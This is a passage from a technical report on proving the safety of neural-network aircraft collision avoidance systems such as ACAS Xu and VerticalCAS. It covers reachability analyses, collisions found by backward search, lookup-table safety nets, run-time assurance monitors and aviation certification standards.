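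This result assumes that the ownship accelerates at exactly the average rate for each climb or descent advisory. Under clear of conflict, it may accelerate at up to 3 ft/s² in either direction. Julian and Kochenderfer then widened all these limits by a tolerance:

| Tolerance (ft/s²) | Guaranteed vertical separation when horizontal separation ends | Guaranteed separation once the set stops changing | Proved safe |
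|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft | yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft | yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | none | no |

A tolerance of 5 ft/s² covers every acceleration that the design of VerticalCAS allows for a climb or descent advisory, though with a margin of only one foot. For clear of conflict, the design allows up to 10.7 ft/s², but the proof covers only 8. The analysis also gives unlikely accelerations the same weight as common ones. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) provides guarantees about probabilities instead of the worst case for networks based on VerticalCAS.

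### Pilot delay

To model a pilot who takes up to three seconds to respond, Julian and Kochenderfer let the ownship follow any of the last few advisories instead of only the newest. Many NMACs became reachable, even with no tolerance on acceleration. For example, the intruder may be just above the ownship when the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship then passes through the intruder's altitude, and the system switches its advice to "climb". The pilot may now follow the earlier advisory to descend, back towards the intruder.

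Julian and Kochenderfer fixed this with a rule outside the network. The software counts reversals, and if the network would reverse a second time, the system keeps the previous advisory. With this rule, the analysis found no reachable NMAC.

The proof doesn't cover slower responses, although the ACAS Xu standard allows five seconds for a first advisory.

### Why turns are harder to verify

HorizontalCAS recommends turns, so calculating the next position involves sines and cosines. Bounds on distance and bearing were very loose. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore trained networks that take the intruder's position as x and y coordinates, and fixed the speeds at 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. Their proof of 1,046 ft of separation assumes that the intruder flies perfectly straight and that the ownship turns at exactly the intended rate. With even a slight tolerance on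 the turn rates, a near midair collision (NMAC) became reachable.

They then reduced the penalty for alerts in the underlying model and retrained the networks, which now alerted more often. The new networks passed with a tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second for both aircraft. This is still a tight limit, since an intruder turning at that rate changes its heading by only 12 degrees in a minute, compared with 180 degrees for one turning at 3 degrees per second.

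The method couldn't prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. Rounding let the modelled intruder get gradually closer than a real one could, until it reached the ownship. Julian and Kochenderfer add that the method can't guarantee safety against any intruder that is at least as manoeuvrable as the ownship, because such an intruder could chase the ownship into an NMAC.

The same analysis shows how long the system can safely ignore one intruder while dealing with another. The proof still succeeds if the intruder starts anywhere outside a circle of radius 6,800 ft centred 4,800 ft ahead of the ownship, but it fails for a circle of radius 6,000 ft centred 4,000 ft ahead. The system can therefore ignore an intruder dead ahead until it is 11,600 ft away, which is less than a quarter of the system's range. Beyond that distance the network's choices don't affect safety, so a future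 analysis could save time by using larger cells there.

### Small drones and the original table

*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues) applied the forward method to 50 prototype networks for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. The paper first measured local robustness by grouping neighbouring table entries that share an advisory into regions and checking whether the network gives that advisory throughout each region. In a sample of about 1% of these regions, the median network gave the expected advisory in 99.66% of the volume, but one network did so in only 67.03%.

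The closed-loop proof nevertheless succeeded, with the ownship at 186 ft/s and the intruder at 142 ft/s. Local robustness is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety, and an unexpected advisory does no harm if later ones still keep the aircraft apart. Cell size mattered more, since the analysis was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells but succeeded with 34.6 million. The finer analysis guaranteed 1,000 ft of horizontal separation when the aircraft lose vertical separation.

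Irfan and colleagues also analysed the lookup table that the networks imitate. The next table gives the horizontal separation, in feet, that they could guarantee both when the intruder may arrive from above or below and when it starts far away at the same altitude.

| Turn-rate tolerance (degrees per second) | Network, any altitude | Lookup table, any altitude | Network, same altitude | Lookup table, same altitude |
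|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 | 2,601 | 2,756 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 410 | 2,545 | 1,789 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 280 | 2,438 | 1,778 |
| 0.3 | not given | not given | 993 | 541 |
| 0.4 | not given | not given | 922 | 485 |
| 0.5 | not given | not given | 820 | 460 |

In every case where the analysis could prove that the lookup table keeps the aircraft at least 500 ft apart, it could prove the same for the networks. This is good evidence that compression did not reduce safety at these speeds. It doesn't show that the networks are safer than the table, because the figures are guaranteed minimum separations and the rounding may affect the table's figures more.

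### Working back from a collision

The original 45 ACAS Xu networks accept a wide range of speeds, which would make a forward analysis far larger. Bak and Tran therefore worked backwards. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight. Both aircraft keep a constant speed. These conditions are much easier than real flight, so the system should at least be safe under them. The method has four steps:

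1. Divide all NMAC states into small sets according to the aircraft's relative position, heading, speeds and previous advisory, and whether their altitude difference is constant or shrinking. The first attempt used 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier, given the advisory that the ownship was following.
3. Round these earlier states to points on a grid and run the network on each point. Discard every point where the network gives a different advisory, because it could not have led to this collision.
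4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, no encounter leads to that collision. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart in one of them, beyond the system's range, the search has found a complete encounter that ends in an NMAC.

Like Jia and Rinard's grid method, this method only requires running the network, but a proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way. The rounding may also cause a collision that would not occur in the original system. Bak and Tran therefore replay each collision with the original networks, and if no NMAC occurs, they halve the grid spacing and search again. They prove that this process eventually either verifies that the rounded system is safe or finds a real failure in the original one.

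### The collisions they found

The search usually found a real failure of the original networks in less than a minute. The table describes four of the encounters. Its last column is calculated from the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran published.

| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Separation in the NMAC | Separation if the ownship had flown straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
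| Crossing paths | 140 | 1,113 | 309 ft | about 490 ft |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | 254 ft | about 4,260 ft |
| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | 499 ft | about 56,000 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | under 500 ft | about 75 ft |

In the tail chase, the intruder is behind the ownship and would pass well to one side. The network advises a right turn when the intruder is about 54,500 ft away and, over the next 54 seconds, turns the ownship into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran find this case especially worrying because of how aviation judges collision avoidance logic. A system that lowers the overall number of NMACs in simulation can still cause some that would not have happened without it.

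In another example, the fast-ownship encounter, the aircraft start at different altitudes, 75 seconds before they lose vertical separation. If the ownship flew straight, they would be more than nine nautical miles apart by then. Instead, the network keeps it turning right for 70 seconds, which brings it close to the intruder just as they lose vertical separation. The separation is only 1.5 ft below the limit, and Bak and Tran think ending the turn a few seconds earlier would have avoided the NMAC.

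In the crossing encounter, the aircraft are on course for an NMAC, and the network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range. Bak and Tran suggest giving the system a longer range, but the strength of the turn seems to matter more. At 140 ft/s, a strong turn has a radius of about 2,700 ft, and holding one in either direction from the first alert would have kept the ownship more than 2,500 ft from the intruder's track. The network mostly advises "weak right", which doubles the radius. The ownship ends up flying in almost the same direction as the intruder, which overtakes it.

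The slow-intruder encounter lasts 159 seconds. Shortly before the NMAC, the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, and its bearing wraps from −π to π. The aircraft barely move, but the bearing input to the network jumps from one end of its range to the other, and the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right". Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the NMAC. Networks that take the intruder's position as x and y coordinates, such as those for HorizontalCAS and ACAS sXu, avoid this jump, but their relative heading input can still wrap.

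### Proofs for limited conditions

Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and tried again. With positions rounded to 250 ft, speeds to 50 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees, they proved that the rounded system is safe. The proof covered 3.7 million sets of NMAC states and took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. When they tried speeds from 950 to 1,000 ft/s, the proof failed, and they searched further and found the fast-ownship encounter.

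The proved range has little practical use, because 1,000 ft/s is about 590 knots, faster than most unmanned aircraft can fly. The analysis also checks separation only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,000 ft/s cross the 1,000 ft width of the NMAC zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets would cover the time in between.

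The ACAS Xu networks were also tested at the fixed speeds of the HorizontalCAS study, 200 and 185 ft/s, and the rounded system passed in 61 seconds. The same networks are therefore safe at one pair of speeds, at least with rounding, and unsafe at others, so the HorizontalCAS and ACAS sXu proofs cannot be assumed to hold at speeds they do not cover.

Well-chosen scenarios can be misleading for the same reason. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues tested the five of these networks that cover aircraft at the same altitude in ten encounters. Each encounter fixes both speeds and headings, but the ownship can start up to 5,000 ft to either side and 200 ft forwards or back. The system gives an advisory every two seconds instead of every second. Two tools found the ownship safe in all ten encounters, one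 in about three minutes per encounter and the other in 39 hours. None of the ten uses the speeds at which Bak and Tran found collisions, so the two results don't conflict.

### Comparison with random simulation

Bak and Tran also simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal conditions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 NMACs on average. With a shrinking altitude difference, the average was 0.07, or about seven NMACs in 150 million encounters. Someone running a single batch would have had about a 93% chance of missing this kind of failure.

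The backward search also found NMACs outside the extreme speeds that had seemed to be the only dangerous ones in the simulations. In the simulated same-altitude failures, the ownship flew at 133 ft/s on average and never faster than 452 ft/s, while the intruder averaged 998 ft/s and never flew slower than 928 ft/s. The backward search found an NMAC with an intruder at 390 ft/s, and its fastest ownship flew at 882 ft/s.

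Forward and backward analysis can also be combined. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) follow a system forwards for most of the period and backwards from its unsafe states for the rest, then check that the two sets of states don't overlap at the time where the two analyses meet. For a simulated car, computing 47 steps forwards and 3 backwards ruled out unsafe states four to seven times faster than computing all 50 forwards. The combination was slower on an easier problem, and they haven't tested it on collision avoidance.

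### Where sensor error enters the loop

A sensor error changes what the network receives but not where the aircraft is. In the forward method, Julian and Kochenderfer therefore enlarge each cell only to determine which advisories the network could give. They then calculate the motion from the original cell, adding pilot delay and turn-rate tolerance at that stage. These effects compound because an enlarged cell allows more advisories, each advisory leads to more cells, and the next second's sensor error enlarges all of those.

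Lin and colleagues handle the error without marking whole cells as reachable. In their analysis of taxiing by camera, x is the aircraft's true state, e is the error, and the controller π steers according to the estimate x + e. They calculate V(x, t), the smallest distance to the runway's edge from time t onwards if the error is as harmful as possible at every moment. In small time steps, the calculation is

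V(x, t) = min{ m(x), minₑ V(x + f(x, π(x + e))Δt, t + Δt) }

Here m(x) is the current distance to the edge, which is negative outside the runway, and f is the rate at which the state changes. The calculation starts at the end of the period, where V equals m, and steps back to the beginning. The aircraft is safe if it starts in a state where V is positive. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis is the continuous version of this calculation, in which Δt shrinks to zero.

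The worst error is often one that persists. Suppose the camera system's estimates of the aircraft's position and heading are too far to the right by 1 m and 2 degrees. The steering rule −0.74p − 0.44θ gives zero steering when 0.74(p + 1) + 0.44 × 2 = 0, so the aircraft settles 2.2 m to the left of the centreline. Errors that change randomly at each moment would mostly cancel out, which makes random simulation too optimistic. In a second test, with a rover driving among obstacles, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state. The simulations produced no collisions from many of the states where the researchers' analysis found one.

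The steering rule for taxiing is simple enough that the worst error can be calculated exactly. The analysis also showed how controllers other than the one proved safe earlier can fail. If a controller reacts too strongly to sideways position, the aircraft overcorrects and leaves the runway. Reacting too strongly to heading can let the aircraft drift off while the controller's estimates suggest it is on course.

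One of the rover's controllers is a neural network, which makes the worst error much harder to find exactly. Lin and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the network's output over every possible estimate, then assumed the worst output within those bounds. This approach is pessimistic but sound. In a simplified version of the test, the region that the NNV verification tool classed as potentially unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs.

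The main obstacle to using this method for collision avoidance is the size of the grid that stores V. Taxiing has three variables, and 101 values for each make about a million points. At the same resolution, the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network would need about ten billion points for every combination of previous advisory and τ. Fixing both speeds, as in HorizontalCAS, would reduce this to about a million.

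### Proofs without a time limit

A proof about the aircraft's motion can also supply an open-loop property that does guarantee safety. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, illustrate this with a car approaching a slower one. If v is the closing speed, p the gap and B the strongest braking, the car can still avoid a collision as long as

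p > v²/(2B)

An engineer first proves, independently of any network, which accelerations keep this condition true until the next decision. If the controller always chooses one of these, the condition holds after the first decision, therefore after the second, and so on. The verifier then only has to show that the network never chooses any other acceleration while the condition holds, which is a property of a single execution of the network.

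Most verifiers accept only straight borders, but v² gives the region a curved one. As with the "safeable" regions for VerticalCAS, straight-line approximations can produce false counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues start with such approximations, then check each counterexample against the true curve. This is feasible because each counterexample belongs to a small region where the same ReLU units stay active, so the network is linear there.

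They applied the method to eight VerticalCAS networks with 270 units each, using an existing proof of which advisories are safe. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 ft above or below and 6 to 40 seconds away. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and verifying each took about 20 minutes. The other six failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one counterexample, the ownship has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, the network then tells it to descend at 1,500 ft/min or more, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

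This doesn't contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS, which covers smaller networks and only states reachable from the start of an encounter. Teuber and colleagues check every state from which the ownship can still avoid an NMAC, including some that may never occur in flight.

The two successful proofs also do not show that the whole system is safe, because a new advisory switches control to another network, which may be one of the six that failed. The analysis also excludes clear-of-conflict advisories, although a missing alert was the most common failure when Julian and colleagues checked VerticalCAS against its safeable regions. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

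## Limiting the network to the regions where it is proved safe

Most proofs so far cover only some of the conditions a system will encounter in service. Bak and Tran's proof for ACAS Xu, for example, applies only when the ownship is flying at 1,000 ft/s or more. Restricting the system to those speeds would rule out almost all unmanned aircraft. A designer can instead use the network only in states that the proof covers, and use a more trustworthy method to choose the advisory in the rest.

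### Networks backed by part of the table

ACAS Xu already has a trusted fallback, the lookup table that the networks imitate. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) treat this table as the specification. Their hybrid design uses networks for most states and a "safety net" that stores the parts of the table where the networks may go wrong. A check module selects between the two.

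To find those parts, they divide the input space into boxes whose corners are tabulated states. A box l passes if

advisories the network can give anywhere in l ⊆ advisories the table gives at the corners of l

If the table gives "weak left" at some corners of a box and "strong left" at the others, the network may give either advisory anywhere in the box. If the verifier can't rule out that the network gives "clear of conflict" somewhere in the box, the box goes into the safety net. In 87% of boxes, all the corners share one advisory, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box.

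DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier, analyzed all the boxes in about 15 minutes. Two complete tools, Reluplex and Planet, then ran for 48 to 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly had left undecided, mainly those where the system orders a turn.

The work covers one pair of speeds, 438 ft/s for the ownship and 414 ft/s for the intruder, with τ at zero. That leaves 304,000 boxes, compared with about 36.8 million for all speeds. Damour and colleagues consider these speeds the worst case most of the time, because slower aircraft get similar advisories. However, Bak and Tran found collisions at some speeds but not others, which is evidence against relying on a single pair.

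Each failed box takes 24 bytes to store, so the safety net's size shows how many boxes failed. Damour and colleagues give a size of 974 kB for a network design from earlier research, which means that about 13% of its boxes failed, and about 4 kB for each of their two preferred designs, which means that fewer than 0.1% failed. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 162 kB and 39 kB for the preferred designs, which would mean 2.2% and 0.5%. For both preferred designs, either set of figures means that the verifiers proved more than 97% of the boxes safe.

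The memory saving is less certain. Christensen and colleagues put the networks in the two designs at 122 and 218 MB. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) puts the networks and safety net together at 65 MB or more for each of the five previous advisories, or at least 325 MB in all. These totals are well below the 4 GB the tables need, but they don't include a safety net for other speeds.

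### Whether the network is still needed

Christensen and colleagues released the first open-source safety nets, for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran each network on every entry of its table and stored the entries it got wrong. The networks were right on 99.65% of entries for HorizontalCAS and 97.77% for VerticalCAS. Because this process checks only the tabulated points, the software first rounds each input to the nearest tabulated point, as in Jia and Rinard's method.

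These networks output an advisory without meaningful scores, so a much simpler design is possible: a plain list that stores each state's advisory in one byte. The tabulated states form a complete grid, so software can calculate where each entry is stored. The table compares this list with the published designs.

| Design | Tabulated states | Published size | Plain list of advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
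| Christensen and colleagues, HorizontalCAS | 2.2 million | 5.0 MB | 2.2 MB |
| Christensen and colleagues, VerticalCAS | 36.5 million | 234 MB | 36.5 MB |
| Boniol and colleagues, ACAS Xu turns | 449 million | 11.9 MB | 449 MB |

Both safety nets are larger than the plain list, so the networks save no memory here. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VerticalCAS design to about 21 MB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the plain list to 18 MB.

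Boniol and colleagues replace the networks with binary decision diagrams, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the binary digits of the inputs and store any repeated series only once. This removes a lot of repetition, because large regions of the table share one advisory. The five diagrams give the same advisory as the tables in every tabulated state. On a desktop computer they took 0.45 microseconds per query on average, compared with 1.58 for the original networks.

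However, the diagrams do not keep the scores. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the diagrams to one intruder, because ACAS Xu combines scores when there are several. For the same reason, neither the diagrams nor Christensen and colleagues' networks can weigh several possible states of one intruder. Networks that reproduce the scores, like those that Damour and colleagues selected, still have an advantage there.

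A network that matches the table will share the table's faults. Boniol and colleagues report that the tables violate four of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked, but this is less serious than it sounds. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the diagrams don't contain, so Boniol and colleagues must have tested different versions of them. The tables violate properties 5 and 7 after previous advisories for which Katz and colleagues didn't check those properties. They checked them after "clear of conflict", where the table satisfies both but the network violates property 7. A safety net built from this table would probably correct that fault.

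### Recognising inputs outside the region

The check module only has to compare each input with the limits of a box. Sensor error doesn't affect the match with the table, because the networks and the table would respond to a wrong reading in the same way. It does matter for a safety property about the aircraft's true positions. Suppose such a proof covers intruders 5,000 to 20,000 ft away, and the measured distance may be wrong by 304 ft. The system should then use the network only for readings from 5,304 to 19,696 ft. In general, the rule is

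lᵢ + εᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ uᵢ − εᵢ for every input i

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the limits of the proved region, zᵢ is the reading and εᵢ is its error bound. If the same advisories are acceptable throughout the region, this guarantees an acceptable one as long as the errors stay within their bounds. The rule can't detect an error that exceeds its bound, because the software never sees the true value.

This rule doesn't work for camera pixels. Software can instead estimate whether an image resembles the training data, but it may accept an image that the network gets wrong or reject one that the network would have handled well.

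### Run-time assurance

Many functions have no table to fall back on, since nobody can list the right steering angle for every possible picture of a taxiway. Engineers can instead surround the network with conventional software that watches the aircraft and takes over when necessary, which they call run-time assurance. The standards organisation ASTM describes how to do this in F3269, first published in 2017 and revised as ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The design has four parts besides the network:

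- An input manager checks incoming data before the other parts use them.
- A safety monitor watches the network's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both.
- A recovery function, such as a conventional controller, keeps the aircraft safe when the network can't.
- A switch passes on the command from either the network or the recovery function.

The network can remain unproved because other parts of the system limit what it can do. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on revising the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that those parts need the level of assurance that the network's function would otherwise require. The system may operate only where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. Designers must fill any gap in this coverage or forbid operation there.

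The monitor also has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s must stay within 10 m of the centreline, its measured position may be off by 1 m, the monitor takes a second to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 2 m/s every second. If the aircraft is heading 10 degrees outwards, it moves 0.9 m sideways during the delay and another 1.1 m while braking, so the monitor must intervene at 7.0 m from the centreline. At 30 degrees, it must intervene at 3.4 m, or at 7.0 m if the aircraft is taxiing at half the speed. ASTM allows thresholds to vary with conditions like these.

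### The taxiing demonstration

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a test of this approach on an aircraft that taxis by camera. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network. The preferred one adds up velocity readings from GPS. Another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, which also occasionally corrects the GPS estimate. If neither is available, a third adds up accelerations from the inertial system. That estimate is useful only briefly, because a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 0.5 m after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute.

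The software selects the monitor whose estimate has the highest confidence, then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, but the system uses it only to decide when the network can resume normal control.

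The team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and ran at 16:00, while another was trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no count of runs, missed interventions or false alarms, so the demonstration can't show how often the system would fail.

Cofer also asks whether monitors and fallbacks can be easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, because the monitors only need a rough position and the fallback can stop the aircraft. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so a collision avoidance fallback has to choose a suitable manoeuvre, which is the problem the network was meant to solve.

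### False readings that look normal

A monitor that reads the same sensor as the network can miss that sensor's errors. If spoofing makes an intruder one mile away appear to be three miles away, the false distance may lie well inside the verified region, and the monitor will then let the network use it.

The best defence is a measurement that the same fault can't affect. ASTM's input manager can compare independently measured values with a model of how they should relate. For collision avoidance, it could compare satellite and transponder distances, as suggested earlier. With error bounds of 608 ft and 246 ft, a difference of more than 854 ft would indicate a fault. This would catch a two-mile error, but a satellite error of up to 1,100 ft could pass if the transponder error was in the same direction. The proof would therefore have to allow for 1,100 ft instead of 608 ft. The check would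 also raise some false alarms, because the satellite bound comes from a 95% figure. It would not detect a wrong bearing.

Several sensors of the same type give less protection. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that steers an aircraft towards the runway's centreline after touchdown. It has three cameras, each with its own network and a filter that rejects unusual images. The flight management system announces a failure if all three networks disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

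This would help if one camera broke, but darkness affects all three at once. The network they studied, trained on TaxiNet images from all conditions, had an average squared error four to six times as large at night as in the daytime conditions. Three copies might make the same mistake and agree, and then the alarm would not sound. Paul and colleagues accept that a network may get a normal-looking image wrong, and they require the components that receive its output to handle the consequences. They also classify the loss of all three outputs during landing as potentially catastrophic, so rejecting more images isn't a complete answer either.

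### Delays and repeated handovers

A fallback also needs enough time to work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 that fell more than 9,000 ft in under ten seconds after its pilot lost consciousness. In the runway system, waiting for 10 cycles prevents a single bad image from triggering an alarm, but it also delays real alarms. During that wait, an aircraft rolling at 40 m/s would travel 400 m at one cycle per second, or 20 m at 20 cycles per second.

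Waiting also reduces repeated switching near a threshold. If the true value is one standard deviation inside the threshold, about 16% of readings will cross it by chance. Requiring three crossings in a row before switching reduces the chance of a false switch at any given moment to 0.4% if the errors are independent, but adds two seconds of delay at one reading per second. Waiting helps much less when errors change slowly. Designers can also set a stricter threshold for returning control to the network than for taking it away.

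In the hybrid ACAS Xu design, repeated switching does little harm because the networks and the safety net follow the same table. A fallback with different logic might command a right turn just after the network commanded a left turn. The HorizontalCAS proof already failed under sensor error because repeated reversals were possible, so a closed-loop proof has to include the monitor, the switch and the fallback as well as the network.

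If a system often uses its fallback, there can also be little reason to have a network. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the original ACAS Xu networks with the tables and found agreement on 92% to 99% of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of states where it calls for a turn. Training on an early version of the table may explain some of this gap. With these networks, a hybrid system would have to use the table for at least 30% of the states that call for a turn. The overall share of proved boxes can be high despite this, because the table gives "clear of conflict" in 95% of states beyond 10,000 ft.

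## What aviation regulators and standards ask for

A network can't fly on a certified aircraft until a regulator approves it, however good its proofs or its fallback. The existing approval process assumes that people wrote the software from requirements, which isn't true of a trained network. Regulators in Europe and the United States are developing additions to that process, but most are still drafts.

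### Hazard classes and assurance levels

To get a function approved, engineers first work out what could happen if it stopped or gave a wrong output, and assign a hazard class to the worst effect. For large aeroplanes, FAA and EASA guidance sets a maximum average failure rate for each class. The class also determines the development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check the software. The last two columns of the table below come from DO-178C, the standard for airborne software.

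| Hazard class | Typical effect | Failures allowed per flight hour | Level | Objectives in DO-178C | Code coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | every condition shown to matter |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | every decision, both ways |
| Major | much higher workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | every statement |
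| Minor | slightly higher workload | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | none |
| No safety effect | none | no limit | E | 0 | none |

Failure rates suit hardware, which breaks at random. A software error produces the same wrong output whenever the same conditions occur, and testing can't establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. DO-178C therefore assigns software no failure rate and instead requires more work at higher software levels. A trained network with fixed weights also repeats its errors, so the same reasoning applies to it.

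The level also depends on the aircraft. For a single-engine piston aeroplane of up to 6,000 lb, FAA guidance allows up to one catastrophic failure per million flight hours and accepts level C software. The same function on an airliner would need level A.

### From a requirement to the code

ARP4754, from the standards body SAE, covers the development of the whole system. Engineers divide the aircraft's functions among systems, then divide each system into software and hardware items. A companion standard, ARP4761, describes the safety assessment that sets the levels. DO-178C covers the software, and DO-254 covers the hardware. Each standard has a European equivalent with a different number, such as ED-12C for DO-178C.

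For levels A to C, DO-178C expects this chain:

1. System requirements state what the system needs from the software.
2. High-level requirements state what the software must do.
3. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly.
4. Source code implements the low-level requirements.
5. A compiler turns the source code into the program that runs on the aircraft.

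Developers record which requirement each piece of code implements and derive their tests from the requirements. They measure which parts of the code the tests have run. Suppose a program must alert when an intruder is within 6,000 ft and closing. One test that triggers the alert runs every statement. Level B requires a second test in which no alert occurs. Level A requires three tests, to show that distance and closure can each change the result on its own. Code that the tests never reach points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. Checking for unreached code is one of the main ways developers find behaviour that nobody asked for.

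### Where a trained network breaks the chain

SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), sets out concerns about applying the existing standards to machine learning. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the report concludes that traditional methods are not enough on their own.

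The first break comes at the low-level requirements, because nobody writes a requirement for an individual weight. Training sets the weights from data. An engineer can link property 3, the requirement to alert when an intruder is close ahead, to an ACAS Xu network, but not to any particular group of its 13,305 parameters. The data partly replace the missing requirements, so a gap in the data has much the same effect as a forgotten requirement.

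Code coverage also loses its value for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. The program that runs an ACAS Xu network mostly repeats the same few lines, which multiply, add and apply max(0, x). An input that makes some of the 300 units active and others inactive runs every line and takes both branches of the max. Testing that one input satisfies the coverage measure used for level A, but it does not show what advisory the network gives for any other input.

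The committee was also concerned about unintended behaviour, which is harder to predict and detect in a network, and about designers being unable to explain an output. Another risk is that differences between the computers used for training and those on the aircraft can slightly change the results.

According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee, the code and hardware that run the network still follow DO-178C and DO-254. The committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software, "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. But it also equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds. These positions are compatible only if a requirement sets the acceptable error in advance. For example, a network that disagrees with its lookup table in 2% of states is "correct" if the requirement allows 2%, though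 someone has to justify that limit.

### Proofs and tools under the existing standards

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C published in 2011, lets developers use formal methods in place of some reviews and tests. The developer must show that the analysis is sound, write the properties in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, and list and justify every assumption. If proofs replace tests, the developer must also show that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. Some tests on the real hardware are still necessary.

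The supplement was written with conventional code in mind, but most of these conditions apply naturally to networks. Completeness is the hardest condition to meet. The ten ACAS Xu properties leave nearly all of most networks' behaviour unspecified, so proving all ten would be far from enough to replace the tests.

DO-330 covers tool qualification, which is the evidence that a tool is reliable enough for its use. A tool needs qualification if developers rely on its output without checking it. The tool qualification level (TQL) runs from 1, the strictest, to 5, and depends on what a fault in the tool could cause.

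| Possible effect of a fault in the tool | Example | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| puts an error into the airborne software | a training program whose output nobody checks | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| misses an error, and its results justify skipping other work | a verifier whose proofs replace separate checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
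| misses an error in the one check it automates | a verifier used for that check only | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

For TQL-5, the user mainly has to show that the tool works as needed in the conditions where they use it. TQL-4 also requires evidence about how the tool was developed, which research groups seldom keep. If the verifier produced a proof certificate, the developer could qualify only the small program that checks the certificate.

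The same reasoning applies to training software. EASA prefers applicants to rely on this software as little as possible and to focus on checking the finished network. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, extends the principle to tools that use AI. Such a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

### EASA's concept paper

EASA's main guidance is its concept paper on machine learning. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with people, including by acting automatically under human oversight (Level 2). A collision avoidance network would probably be Level 1 if it only advised a remote pilot, and probably Level 2 if an autopilot flew the manoeuvre while the pilot supervised.

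EASA states that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but it can apply the paper to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the normal rules don't cover. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* draws on EASA's framework because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

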